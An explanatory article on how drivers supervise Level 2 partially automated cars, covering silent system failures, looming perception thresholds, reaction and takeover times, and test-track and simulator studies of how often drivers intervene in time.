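# Human supervision of partially automated cars: what drivers can perceive, how often they intervene in time, and which failures go unseen

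## What must the driver of a Level 2 car supervise?

A partially automated car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. Millions of cars on the road can already do this. Engineers call it Level 2, from the standards body SAE International's six-level scale, which runs from no automation (Level 0) to a car that needs no driver anywhere (Level 5). A Level 2 car is safe only if the driver notices the system's errors soon enough to correct them.

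### Two functions at once

Ordinary cruise control holds a speed that the driver has chosen. Adaptive cruise control also eases off or brakes to keep a distance from a slower vehicle ahead, then speeds up again once the lane clears. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK Department for Transport, separates versions that can stop the car in a queue from versions that work only above a minimum speed. Lane centring uses a camera to find the lane markings and keeps making small steering corrections to hold the car near the middle of its lane.

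Level 2 combines steering and speed control. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, by the safety engineer Koopman, gives a test that any owner can apply. A car has a Level 2 feature if it can follow a lane round a curve and adjust its speed to the vehicle ahead at the same time. Brand names are a poor guide to a car's level. Carsten and colleagues list three different functions that carmakers sell as "lane keeping assist": one briefly nudges the car when it is about to leave its lane, one steadily lightens the driver's steering effort, and one does the steering itself.

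SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of the standard, excludes both the brief nudge and automatic emergency braking (AEB) from its six levels because they act for a moment and do not change the driver's role. AEB brakes when its sensors indicate an imminent collision. It does not count toward a car's level, though a Level 2 car may well have it.

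The levels are easiest to tell apart by whether the driver or the system monitors the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in which the US road-safety regulator tells carmakers which crashes to report, gives plain versions of the SAE definitions. The system handles either steering or speed at Level 1 and both together at Level 2, but the driver monitors the road at both levels. At Level 3 the system handles steering and speed and monitors the road under the conditions it supports, and the driver must be ready to take back control on request. The driver's job therefore hardly changes until Level 3, although what the car appears to do changes most between Levels 1 and 2.

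### The driver's share of the work

The full SAE definition of Level 2 divides the dynamic driving task, meaning every real-time function that driving in traffic requires, between the system and the driver. The system controls steering and speed. The driver, at all times, does the rest of the task, supervises the system and intervenes as safety requires, decides when the system should be on or off, and immediately takes over the whole task when necessary. In NHTSA's summary, the driver must "remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task".

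The driver of a Level 2 car must still watch the road for hazards such as pedestrians, debris and closed lanes. The driver must also check whether the car is responding to them, a task that doesn't exist in ordinary driving.

Canellas and Haga (2020) argue in *Unsafe At Any Level* that nobody should have designed a job this way. They come from research on automation in aviation and military operations, where this practice is called leftover allocation. Engineers automate whatever they can and assume that a person will do the rest. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone on a two-person team where only the other member has the instructions. The driver knows only that the teammate may stop without notice and that any failure will be the driver's fault. They add that researchers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up pure monitoring for long.

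SAE International has a fair reply to part of this. Its levels describe the role each party is expected to play, not how well they play it, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. That is a sensible way to build a classification, but it means the label "Level 2" is no evidence that drivers can do what the role requires. Canellas and Haga's complaint still applies to any carmaker or regulator who treats it as such evidence. The label is also not a measurement of the car, because manufacturers assign the level themselves, according to what they intend the feature to be. Koopman points out that a car that handles junctions and traffic lights almost like a robotaxi can remain at Level 2 as long as its maker holds a human supervisor responsible for safety.

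### The systems on sale

Level 2 systems vary widely at the end of 2026. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways while a camera tracks the driver's eyes. The latest version is 1.4, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford plans a second generation for 2027, on an electric pickup called the Fathom. According to Levin's *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*, the new system should handle interchanges and merges along a chosen route, which current BlueCruise cannot, but the driver will still have to supervise it. GM's Super Cruise, sold since 2017, similarly lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road. It is available in more than 20 models, according to AP's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*.

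Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the most ambitious of the three and is designed to drive from the owner's driveway to the destination. Tesla no longer sells its simpler Autopilot package and since February 2026 has offered Full Self-Driving only by subscription. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system, like the other two. Even when a system is hands-free, the driver must watch the road as closely as before.

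Carmakers want to move beyond systems that drivers must supervise. GM intends to launch an "eyes-off" (Level 3) system on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports plans to extend it to the company's big pickups and SUVs. But Mercedes-Benz and BMW both offered Level 3 in the United States and then returned to systems that require the driver to watch the road, because costs were high and demand was weak, according to a Vietnamese report, *GM sắp có công nghệ chạy ôtô cao tốc*. Supervised driving will likely continue for some years.

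### Three kinds of failure

The car warns the driver of some failures. When it detects that it cannot continue, it issues a take-over request, a signal for the driver to resume control. Carsten and colleagues show a take-over request from a Tesla that has met a technical limit or fault. They also show a similar-looking message that does not indicate a problem with the car and appears when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for too long.

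An announcement helps if the driver notices it. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80 percent of participants in an early Ford trial, which used GM's Super Cruise as a benchmark, missed critical warning cues when the system disengaged. Ford ran its research before BlueCruise went on sale and says it then improved the displays and the wording of the alerts, so the figure is not a miss rate for today's cars.

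A Level 2 car is allowed to fail silently, which means the driver must notice the failure without any warning. Level 3 by definition includes a request to take over, but Koopman notes that a Level 2 system has no obligation to warn anyone of a problem. He gives the example of a hypothetical car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and then approaches the thousandth without slowing. A driver would keep a foot near the brake if the car stopped at only half the signs, but hardly anyone would after 999 correct stops. A silent failure can also be an unwanted action, such as a sudden swerve or a burst of acceleration. Koopman regards the most abrupt of these as design defects because no ordinary driver could react fast enough to correct them.

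In the remaining cases, the system works as its engineers intended, but the driver wrongly expects it to cover more than it does. BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control slows for traffic, but above 62 mph (100 km/h) it stops responding to stationary objects, Jacobs reports. Ford designed it this way to prevent "phantom braking", the sudden slowdowns that bridges and roadside signs can trigger. A driver who has repeatedly felt the car pull up behind slow queues has little reason to suspect that it won't do the same for a stopped car at motorway speed. Federal investigators are examining this behaviour after two Fords hit stationary cars in 2024. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) remains as a backstop, though it may not respond in time at high speed or in poor visibility.

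Better manuals would fix only some of this. In the same Super Cruise trial, a quarter of participants assumed that the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared, and a plain sentence in the manual might have corrected them. Other limits are matters of degree: a driver may know that the system needs visible lane markings but not how worn the paint can get before the camera can no longer detect it, which is why Koopman wants the car to enforce such limits itself.

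A silent failure and a mistaken expectation look the same to the driver because in both cases the car continues towards the obstacle and no alert sounds. Engineers can later trace a silent failure to a fault and fix it. After a mistaken expectation, they may find every component working properly, in which case either the system's limit or drivers' beliefs about it must change. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* found a similar mix of problems among BlueCruise users: some had not understood the system's limits, some had not heeded its warnings, and some had not had time to.

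### From failure to recovery

The different kinds of failure all unfold over time. When a silent failure begins, the driver at first has nothing to notice. A cue then develops, such as the vehicle ahead growing larger in the windscreen or the car drifting sideways, until it passes the perception threshold, the smallest change that a driver notices. The driver recognises that the car is not dealing with the situation, and brakes or steers. The car travels some distance further as it responds.

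Three durations cover this chain. Call the time from the start of the failure until its cue becomes perceptible P. The reaction delay, R, runs from that moment to the driver's first braking or steering input, so it includes both recognition and movement; Koopman's "perception-response time" has the same start and end, and he puts it anywhere from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds, depending on how much thought the situation needs. C is the time that the car needs to respond. If T is the time from the start of the failure to the impact, or to the moment the car leaves its lane, supposing that nobody acts, then the driver succeeds only when

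P + R + C < T

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how little time the driver can have. A car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. The system should begin slowing 150 metres away but does not, so T is 150 ÷ 30, or 5 seconds. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 56 metres to stop. It would cover that distance in 1.9 seconds at its original speed, so C is 1.9 seconds. (The stop itself takes 3.75 seconds, but slowing also delays the impact, so C is based on stopping distance.) If the cue takes 1 second to become perceptible and the driver reacts 1.5 seconds later, the sum is 4.4 seconds and the car stops with about 19 metres to spare. If the driver takes one second longer to react, the sum is 5.4 seconds and the car hits the vehicle at about 48 km/h, even with the same braking.

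Sideways errors can leave the driver even less time. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on either side. If it drifts at 0.4 metres per second, it reaches the line in 2 seconds. The quicker of the two drivers above needed 2.5 seconds from the start of the failure to the first input, so the car would already be over the line.

In the same inequality, an immediate take-over request that the driver notices reduces P almost to zero. It doesn't change C, and R still depends on what the driver was doing when the alert sounded. A mistaken expectation tends to increase R, because a driver who is confident that the car will brake waits longer before concluding that it won't.

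### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The driver in the example who hit the stationary vehicle at 48 km/h did intervene, but whether that counts as successful supervision depends on the measure. The intervention rate is the share of system failures in which the driver acts at all. The prevention rate is the share in which the driver acts early enough to avert a crash. Takeovers per distance is how often drivers take control per mile or kilometre for any reason, including because they want to leave the motorway or dislike the car's lane position.

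A hypothetical fleet covers a million kilometres and meets 100 failures, each of which would end in a crash if the driver did nothing. These figures are chosen for easy counting and are far worse than real ones. Drivers act in 80 of the 100 failures, but in 20 of those they brake or steer too late. The intervention rate is therefore 80 percent and the prevention rate 60 percent. Over the same distance, drivers take control 5,000 times, or 5 times per 1,000 kilometres, but only 80 of those takeovers are responses to a failure. If the number of other takeovers halved or doubled, takeovers per kilometre would change a great deal, but the prevention rate would stay the same.

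The prevention rate bears most directly on safety, but it is the hardest of the three to obtain. NHTSA collects reports of crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. A failure that a driver caught in time produces no such report. Companies do not have to report how far their cars have travelled, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, and some cars record too little to establish whether the system was on. Ford has reported one billion hands-free miles since 2021. But the intervention rate and the prevention rate are both fractions of the number of failures, which neither the crash reports nor the mileage provides.

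## When does a failure become visible to the driver?

How soon a driver can perceive a silent failure depends partly on geometry, which can easily be worked out by hand for both a growing image and a sideways drift. How much growth or drift a person needs before noticing is harder to determine.

### A car that does not brake

An object of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W/d in the driver's eye, in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). A car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away fills 0.018 radians, or about one degree. Suppose the gap closes at speed v. After a short time t the distance has shrunk to d − vt, so the angle has grown from W/d to W/(d − vt). The increase is Wvt/(d(d − vt)). Dividing by t, and letting t become very small, gives the rate of growth:

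looming = Wv/d²

As a driver approaches a stationary car, its image hardly grows for most of the approach and then grows quickly, because the rate of growth, called looming, is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. At 33.5 metres per second (75 mph), looming is 0.0007 radians per second at 300 metres, 0.0027 at 150 metres and 0.024 at 50 metres.

Researchers commonly put the perception threshold at about 0.003 radians per second. Setting Wv/d² equal to 0.003, with a width W of 1.8 metres and a closing speed v of 33.5 metres per second, gives a distance d of about 142 metres. At that distance, the driver is 4.2 seconds from impact. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared requires the distance covered in 2.1 of those seconds, which leaves about 2.1 seconds for the driver to react.

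When the gap closes faster, looming reaches the threshold at a greater distance but with less time left before impact. If the car ahead is moving and the gap closes at only 10 metres per second, looming reaches 0.003 at 77 metres, 7.7 seconds before impact.

A driver who sees the car closing on an obstacle can't yet tell from that alone that the system has failed, because a working car also closes on the obstacle while it slows down. Suppose the system normally brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. From 75 mph it must start braking 187 metres away, so the failure begins when it doesn't brake there. Looming crosses the threshold about 1.35 seconds later (the time P in the inequality from the previous section), when the car is 142 metres from the obstacle. A working car would have slowed to 29 metres per second by that point, and the image would be growing at 0.0026 radians per second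 instead of 0.0030. Few people could tell those rates apart by eye. The missing sensation of braking is probably the better clue, provided the driver knows when to expect it.

### Where the threshold comes from

The figure of 0.003 comes from *Scaling of Relative Velocity Between Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Mortimer, 1996), in which four groups of people rated closing speeds as ratios of one another. Participants could do this only when the image of the vehicle ahead was growing faster than about 0.003 radians per second. The test is demanding because a person may notice that a gap is closing well before they can tell that it is closing twice as fast as another.

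The result also varied a good deal between groups. Engineering students found ratios easier to handle than members of the public and rated speeds more accurately, so some of the variation may reflect comfort with ratios more than eyesight. Even above the threshold, people underestimated differences in speed. Perceived speed rose roughly as the 0.8 power of real speed, so a doubled closing speed seemed only about 1.7 times as fast.

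Mortimer, Hoffmann and Kiefer (2014) report in *The Psychological and Accident Reconstruction “Thresholds” of Drivers' Detection of Relative Velocity* that studies based on accident reconstruction suggest a threshold about ten times larger than the 0.003 supported by laboratory, simulator and driving studies. They conclude that the lower value is the true perceptual threshold.

The stationary car example suggests how both figures could arise. Looming reaches 0.003 at 142 metres and 0.03 at 45 metres, 2.9 seconds later. A driver who noticed the closing gap at 142 metres but took 2.9 seconds to start braking would leave the same skid marks as one who first noticed it at 45 metres and braked at once. Drivers who crash are also more likely than others to have been looking elsewhere. The larger figure is therefore a poor guide to when drivers can first see that the gap is closing, though it may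 be a fair guide to when some of them act.

Laboratory thresholds can also overestimate what drivers can perceive, because the observer is usually stationary. In Gould's *Perceptual Errors in Judging the Approach of Motor Vehicles*, simulated self-motion made people significantly worse at detecting that a car or motorcycle was approaching.

### Narrow, dark and unlit vehicles

Looming is proportional to width, so it becomes perceptible later for narrow vehicles. Gould found poorer detection thresholds for motorcycles than for cars, and a high-visibility vest made no significant difference. With the same threshold of 0.003 and the same closing speed of 75 mph, the looming of a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide would become perceptible at about 95 metres, 2.8 seconds before impact. If motorcycles also need a higher threshold, the distance and time would be shorter.

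In the dark, a driver may make out only part of a vehicle's width, and that part determines when the vehicle reaches the threshold. Muttart (2016), in training slides on crash investigation, calls it the "discernible" width. If the driver can see only a pair of lights 0.6 metres apart on a stopped lorry, the pair reaches the threshold at 82 metres, with 2.4 seconds left. The slides cite a 2003 finding that trucks are eight times more likely to be rear-ended at night. Darkness may not explain all of that increase, since tired and drunk drivers are also more common at night.

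The looming threshold may not matter for an unlit vehicle. Suppose the headlights first reveal a dark, stationary car at 60 metres. At 75 mph, that is 1.8 seconds before impact, and the image is already growing at 0.017 radians per second, more than five times the threshold. The closing speed is obvious as soon as the car is visible, but stopping takes 70 metres even if the driver brakes instantly. Glare from low sun or oncoming headlights can also delay detection by hiding the outline of the vehicle ahead. At this speed, the driver loses 0.9 seconds of response time for every 30 metres that the vehicle stays hidden.

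Brake lights can alert a driver before looming does, if the vehicle ahead is braking and the driver is looking at it. In a daytime road test, Summala, Lamble and Laakso had drivers look at displays inside the car while the car in front braked. Drivers were substantially worse at detecting the brake lights when they looked towards the speedometer. When they looked at the middle of the dashboard console, the brake lights did not help at all, and experienced drivers were no better than inexperienced ones at noticing the closing gap with their peripheral vision.

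### Does the evidence add up over time?

With a fixed threshold, a driver would detect an approach at the same rate of looming whether that rate had built up slowly or quickly. In the alternative account, evidence accumulation, the brain continuously adds up the looming, together with some random noise, and the driver notices the approach when the total reaches a set level. Weak looming over a long time can then have the same effect as strong looming over a short time.

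Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues compared the two accounts in *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (2021). Participants watched a picture of the back of a car, sized as if it were 20 or 40 metres away. After a random wait, the picture grew as if the car were slowing at 0.7 or 0.35 metres per second squared, without brake lights. Participants pressed a key as soon as they saw the car coming closer. The analysis included 22 people, who averaged 182 trials each.

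The rate of looming at which participants responded varied across the four conditions. Average response times ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 seconds. A rough calculation from those times puts looming at the key press at nearly 0.004 radians per second in the condition with the fastest responses and about 0.001 in the one with the slowest. In an earlier test-track experiment with real cars, drivers also detected closing at a lower rate of looming from 40 metres than from 20.

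A fixed threshold set at the average would predict detection too early when looming grows fast and too late when it grows slowly. Adding noise to the threshold model might correct this, because random fluctuations would sometimes push weak looming over the threshold. Markkula and colleagues tried this, but the accumulation model, with the same number of adjustable parameters, still fitted better for all but one participant. *Dynamic Estimation of Oncoming Vehicle Range and Range Rate*, a University of California study, also found evidence against an absolute threshold and described the task as picking out a signal from noise.

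Braking on a road is very different from pressing a key in a dark laboratory. *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle* (Xue, Markkula and Yan, 2018) compared models with brake response times from a driving simulator. A looming threshold could not reproduce the spread of those times. The model that fit best accumulated evidence from both looming and the onset of the brake lights.

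All their models did better with relative looming, which is the image's growth rate divided by its size. Dividing Wv/d² by W/d cancels the width and leaves v/d, which is one divided by the time to collision. This suggests that braking depends more on how soon drivers will hit something than on how fast its image grows, although growth in a very small image may still be hard to see.

Accumulation therefore explains braking better than a fixed threshold does. Markkula and colleagues warn against using fixed thresholds in road-safety work and in court, where experts use them to argue whether an attentive driver could have avoided a crash. The estimated moment of detection can be wrong by several seconds. For the 75 mph example, 0.003 is still a reasonable rough guess, because looming at 142 metres is building up faster than in the slowest laboratory condition and more slowly than in the fastest.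 It would be a worse guess for a car slowly closing on slightly slower traffic.

If evidence has to build up, what the driver was doing beforehand also matters. A study of 60 drivers over more than 6,500 miles, published by NHTSA, found that they tended to glance away from the road when the image of the car ahead was not growing, whatever the distance. That is sensible unless the car ahead brakes suddenly. When adaptive cruise control holds a steady gap, the image does not grow, so the driver may be looking away when a failure begins.

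Drivers' expectations of the system may also affect when they notice a failure. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, describe earlier work in which adaptive cruise control silently failed to brake and drivers reacted later than when driving manually. Two versions of the accumulation model reproduced the delay. In one, the driver gathers evidence more slowly. In the other, the driver ignores the looming that a working system would normally produce, and so would start accumulating evidence only when the looming exceeded that level.

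Data from real roads offer some support for this. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers from partially automated cars during ordinary lane keeping and car following. They modelled how drivers braked after taking over, then applied the model to the seconds before, while the system was still driving. Disengagement was more likely to follow when looming was greater than it would have been if the car had braked as the model predicted a human would.

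The car could keep closing on the vehicle ahead after the driver took over. In 78.5 percent of the 2,031 cases in which it was still closing at disengagement, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The data do not show whether drivers act once a threshold is reached or after accumulating evidence. Failures that no driver noticed would not appear among the takeovers.

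### A car that drifts sideways

When steering fails, the time a car takes to leave its lane depends on how far its heading is off. A car travelling at 30 metres per second on a straight road might have 0.9 metres between each side and the lane line. If it points 1 degree away from the lane's direction, it moves sideways at 30 × sin 1°, or 0.52 metres per second, and reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. With an error of 0.1 degrees, it takes 17 seconds.

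If the driver notices the drift once the car is 0.3 metres off its path, they would notice the 1-degree error after 0.6 seconds, with 1.1 seconds left before the car reaches the line. They would notice the 0.1-degree error after 5.7 seconds, with 11.5 seconds left.

The fast failure is obvious but leaves the driver little time, while the slow one leaves plenty of time but for several seconds looks like a car's normal wander within its lane. Correcting every small deviation would mean steering constantly, which would defeat the purpose of lane centring. Waiting for clearer evidence is therefore reasonable, and it does little harm at first. A driver who notices only at 0.6 metres still has 5.7 seconds left in the slow failure, but only 0.6 seconds in the fast one.

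### Silent steering failures in a simulator

Mole and colleagues measured how people respond across this range. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car as it took a bend of 80 metres radius at 8 metres per second (18 mph) on a road 3 metres wide. During each 15-second trial, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turn without warning, phasing it in over half a second to avoid a jolt. A real car might make a similar error if its camera lost a lane boundary and began to follow another mark on the road. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over.

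The experiment used 28 failure conditions. The harshest would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds if the driver did nothing, and the gentlest in 19.5 seconds. Four conditions came up six times each so that the experimenters could see how much one person's responses varied. Each participant completed 192 trials, half while also listening for target letters in a stream of speech.

For drivers without the listening task, the average time left at takeover was close to 0.33 seconds plus 0.36 times the time that the failure allowed. This formula gives these averages for the four repeated failures.

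| Time to leave the road if nobody acts | Error in rate of turn | Average response time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 5.7° per second | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 1.2° per second | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 0.5° per second | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 0.3° per second | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

For every extra second that a failure allowed, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond and had about 0.36 seconds more to spare when they did. The third column would be constant if drivers had a fixed response time, and the last column would be constant if they always waited until the same number of seconds remained. Mole and colleagues point out that drivers could produce this pattern by responding to accumulated error, since a small error has to last longer to add up to the same total.

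The same results can be used to check the 0.3-metre assumption. Calculating from the speed, turning error and response time, the car had drifted roughly 0.3 metres by takeover in the harshest of the four repeated failures and roughly 0.6 metres in the gentlest. Those distances include drift while participants pulled the paddle, so they noticed the failure somewhat earlier. The assumption is about right for people who are watching closely, but any single figure is only approximate for drift, as it is for looming.

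Without the listening task, drivers made every takeover while the car was still on the road. Across the whole experiment, the car left the road only nine times, in 0.25 percent of trials. In about 14 percent of the analysed trials, time ran out before the driver took over. The milder failures would not have taken the car off the road by then, so these drivers may not have missed anything important. But a driver can evidently watch a slow fault for many seconds without acting on it.

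Variation from one trial to the next in the same person made up about 61 percent of the predicted spread in responses, and differences between people made up about 35 percent, so choosing better drivers would remove only part of the uncertainty.

Mole and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen on ordinary British roads if a car started going straight in the middle of a bend. On a typical rural bend at 60 mph, the car would cross the edge of its lane in 1.6 seconds, and on a motorway bend at 70 mph, in 2.7 seconds. For a failure that leaves 2 seconds before the car crosses the lane edge, the model predicts that 1.3 percent of attempts to recover would come too late, or 4.4 percent when the driver is also doing the listening task.

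Mole and colleagues regard such figures as a best case, because their participants had no traffic to deal with, looked straight ahead and knew that the steering would keep going wrong. The simulator did not move or make vehicle sounds, so drivers in a real car might notice some failures sooner, but surprise probably has a larger effect. Earlier research on announced takeovers suggests that drivers who do not expect one take about a second longer to respond. When Mole and colleagues added one second to their predictions, the car left its lane in more than 75 percent of failures on both bends.

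## How long does a driver take to respond?

The reaction delay, R in the inequality, depends partly on what the driver expects the car to do.

### The steps between seeing and stopping

Suppose a driver is glancing at the dashboard when traffic ahead stops and the system does not brake. The driver must look back at the road, recognise that the gap is closing and the car isn't slowing, decide whether to brake or steer, and move a foot or hand. These steps make up R. The brakes then take a moment to reach full force, partly because people press the pedal progressively. This delay comes after the driver's first input, so it adds to C, the time the car needs to respond. If braking rises evenly to 8 metres per second squared over half a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 7 metres more to stop than it would with instant full braking, which is about the same as if the driver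 had reacted a quarter of a second later.

A driver who is already watching the road with a hand on the wheel skips most of the looking and moving steps. Level 2 differs most from ordinary driving in the decision step, because a supervising driver who is looking straight at the obstacle can still lose time judging whether the car is about to act.

### A road designer's 2.5 seconds

Discussions of driver reactions often use 2.5 seconds, a figure that comes from road design. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) uses it in its design guide to calculate how far ahead drivers must be able to see on a bend or over a crest. The designer adds the distance a car covers in 2.5 seconds to the distance it needs to stop under fairly gentle braking, at 3.4 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, that is 75 metres plus 132 metres, or 207 metres.

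AASHTO chose an allowance of 2.5 seconds to cover nearly everyone, including older drivers and people caught by surprise. It says this exceeds the reaction time of at least 90 percent of drivers. In one test cited in its guide, drivers who expected to brake had a median reaction time of 0.66 seconds, and one in ten took 1.5 seconds or longer. Surprise adds roughly another second, so an alert driver usually responds in well under 2.5 seconds. A generous figure makes sense for roads because overestimating the delay makes a hill crest slightly gentler than necessary.

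AASHTO's reaction time makes less sense as a general figure for Level 2. It is longer than a typical alert driver needs, but a supervising driver could take even longer. AASHTO meant it for people who were driving the car themselves and had no reason to think that anything else would brake for them.

### Takeover times after a request

Most takeover research concerns Level 3, where the driver may do something else until the car issues a take-over request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually identify by a small turn of the wheel or a press of the brake pedal.

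The review includes an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, which is close to AASHTO's figure only by coincidence. AASHTO meant its allowance to cover almost all drivers, and many drivers take longer than the average. Some drivers also take much longer than most. In one experiment where the takeover wasn't urgent, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

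Much of the variation comes from the situation. In one experiment covered by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in light traffic took 2.58 seconds on average with nothing else to do and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. In dense traffic, the averages were 3.52 and 3.66 seconds, so traffic slowed them by almost a second and the conversation by much less. Reading may be more disruptive than talking because it occupies the eyes. In another experiment, drivers were reading before they took over, and young drivers averaged 3.61 seconds and older drivers 4.33. Those takeovers were also less urgent, so reading may not explain the longer times.

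Drivers tend to respond faster when the situation is urgent. Researchers vary the urgency by changing the time budget, which is the time between the request and the point where the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what it can handle. In one of the reviewed experiments, drivers took 2.1 seconds on average with a budget of 3 seconds, 3.0 seconds with a budget of 7 and 3.5 seconds with a budget of 11. With a budget of 15 seconds, the average fell to 3.1. Other experiments found smaller increases in response time with longer budgets, and one found a slight decrease.

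Each extra second of time budget goes with about 0.27 seconds of extra takeover time, according to a literature review cited in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022). In the silent steering failures that Mole and colleagues studied, each extra second added about 0.64 seconds. The difference is plausible because a driver who hears a request already knows that something is wrong, so extra time just allows a less hurried response. In a silent failure, extra time usually means that the failure develops more slowly and therefore takes longer to notice.

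A takeover continues after the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended, and found that drivers had about 6 seconds left on average to understand the traffic and complete a manoeuvre. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, report that earlier research suggested a total of about 7 seconds was safe, while the United Nations regulation for Level 3 lane keeping requires at least 10. They find no universally accepted safe figure.

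None of these averages measures how quickly drivers respond to silent failures at Level 2. A driver who is supervising properly is already watching the road and could respond much faster than someone who has to put down a book. But without a request to take over, the driver may never realise they need to act, and an average takeover time cannot include a driver who never takes over.

### No warning after half an hour of good driving

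In a test-track experiment near Gothenburg, some drivers did nothing even though they were looking at a stationary obstacle ahead. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed 76 people who supervised a car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat secretly helped to simulate a highly reliable assisted-driving system. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed the obstacle, either a balloon shaped like a car or a bag of rubbish, about 60 metres or 3 seconds away. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

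This was technically a mistaken expectation rather than a silent failure, although the two look the same to the driver. The experimenters had told participants that the system had limits and that they would have to handle, for example, objects in the lane.

Of the 76 drivers, 28 percent hit the obstacle. Perceptual limits alone are unlikely to explain the collisions. At 60 metres and 70 km/h, the image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows at about 0.01 radians per second, three times the usual threshold for detecting that growth. Hard braking from that speed takes about 24 metres, so a driver had about 1.9 seconds to start braking. That is short but feasible for an alert person, and the drivers who avoided the obstacle generally did so by steering.

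*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis covering this and several related experiments, reports from video recordings that all the drivers were mostly looking at the road during the event, and all but one visibly reacted with surprise. Some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and the others who crashed were late at every step. Drivers evidently noticed the balloon car sooner than the smaller bag, since they showed surprise earlier, but they didn't start steering any earlier.

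In interviews, 95 percent of those who crashed said that they had expected the car to act. Only people who reported high trust in the system crashed, although they rated their trust after the event, when the crash itself may have coloured their answers. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to when they started steering. In terms of the steps above, most of the delay seems to lie in the decision, because the drivers were waiting for the car to do something. (Drivers' attention during the preceding half hour may also have mattered.)

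### The same obstacle after a take-over request

Pipkorn and colleagues later repeated the balloon-car event with a simulated system that was fully responsible for driving until it issued a take-over request. Participants could read or use a tablet until then. The request came 9 seconds before the obstacle for 17 drivers and 18 seconds before it for 16. Drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds to regain control. The car ahead still moved aside about 3 seconds before the obstacle, so drivers had about 6 or 15 seconds to prepare before the obstacle came fully into view.

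None of the 33 drivers crashed. On average, they reached each stage after the following times.

| Time from the request to | Request 9 s before obstacle | Request 18 s before obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the dashboard display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| System switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road until the obstacle | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

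The early request worked because it gave drivers time to finish preparing, so they were already driving when the obstacle appeared. If the request had come only then, with 3 seconds left, the average driver would barely have had time to look up.

A request well in advance probably helps, but the results do not show how much of the difference between a 28 percent crash rate and zero was due to the request, although Pipkorn roughly credits the request with all of it. The 28 percent comes from a separate experiment with different instructions. The experiment with no crashes also had a third group, 15 drivers who used only adaptive cruise control and received no request, and none of them crashed either. If their true crash rate had been 28 percent, a run of 15 drivers without a crash would happen less than once in 100 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Having to steer may have kept these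 drivers ready to avoid an obstacle, and all 15 said that they had noticed the obstacle before the car ahead moved aside. Zero crashes among 33 people is also consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 9 percent.

The bigger limitation for Level 2 is that a car can only announce a problem it has detected. Here the experimenters knew where the obstacle was. In a silent failure, the system has either missed the obstacle or misjudged it, so it issues no request.

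A timely request also doesn't guarantee that drivers look at the road. Pipkorn describes an experiment on public roads in which 30 people each received four requests during an hour's drive. Everyone switched the system off within 10 seconds. But after 72 percent of requests they looked first at the instrument display, where the message appeared, and about 5 percent of participants switched the system off without looking ahead at all. Drivers took 15 seconds to watch the road as much as they did in manual driving. The time to switch off therefore underestimates how long drivers need to be ready.

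All the participants in these experiments worked for Volvo Cars, though not on developing automated driving. They had also practised switching the system on and off before the take-over-request experiment on the test track. Other drivers could well be slower.

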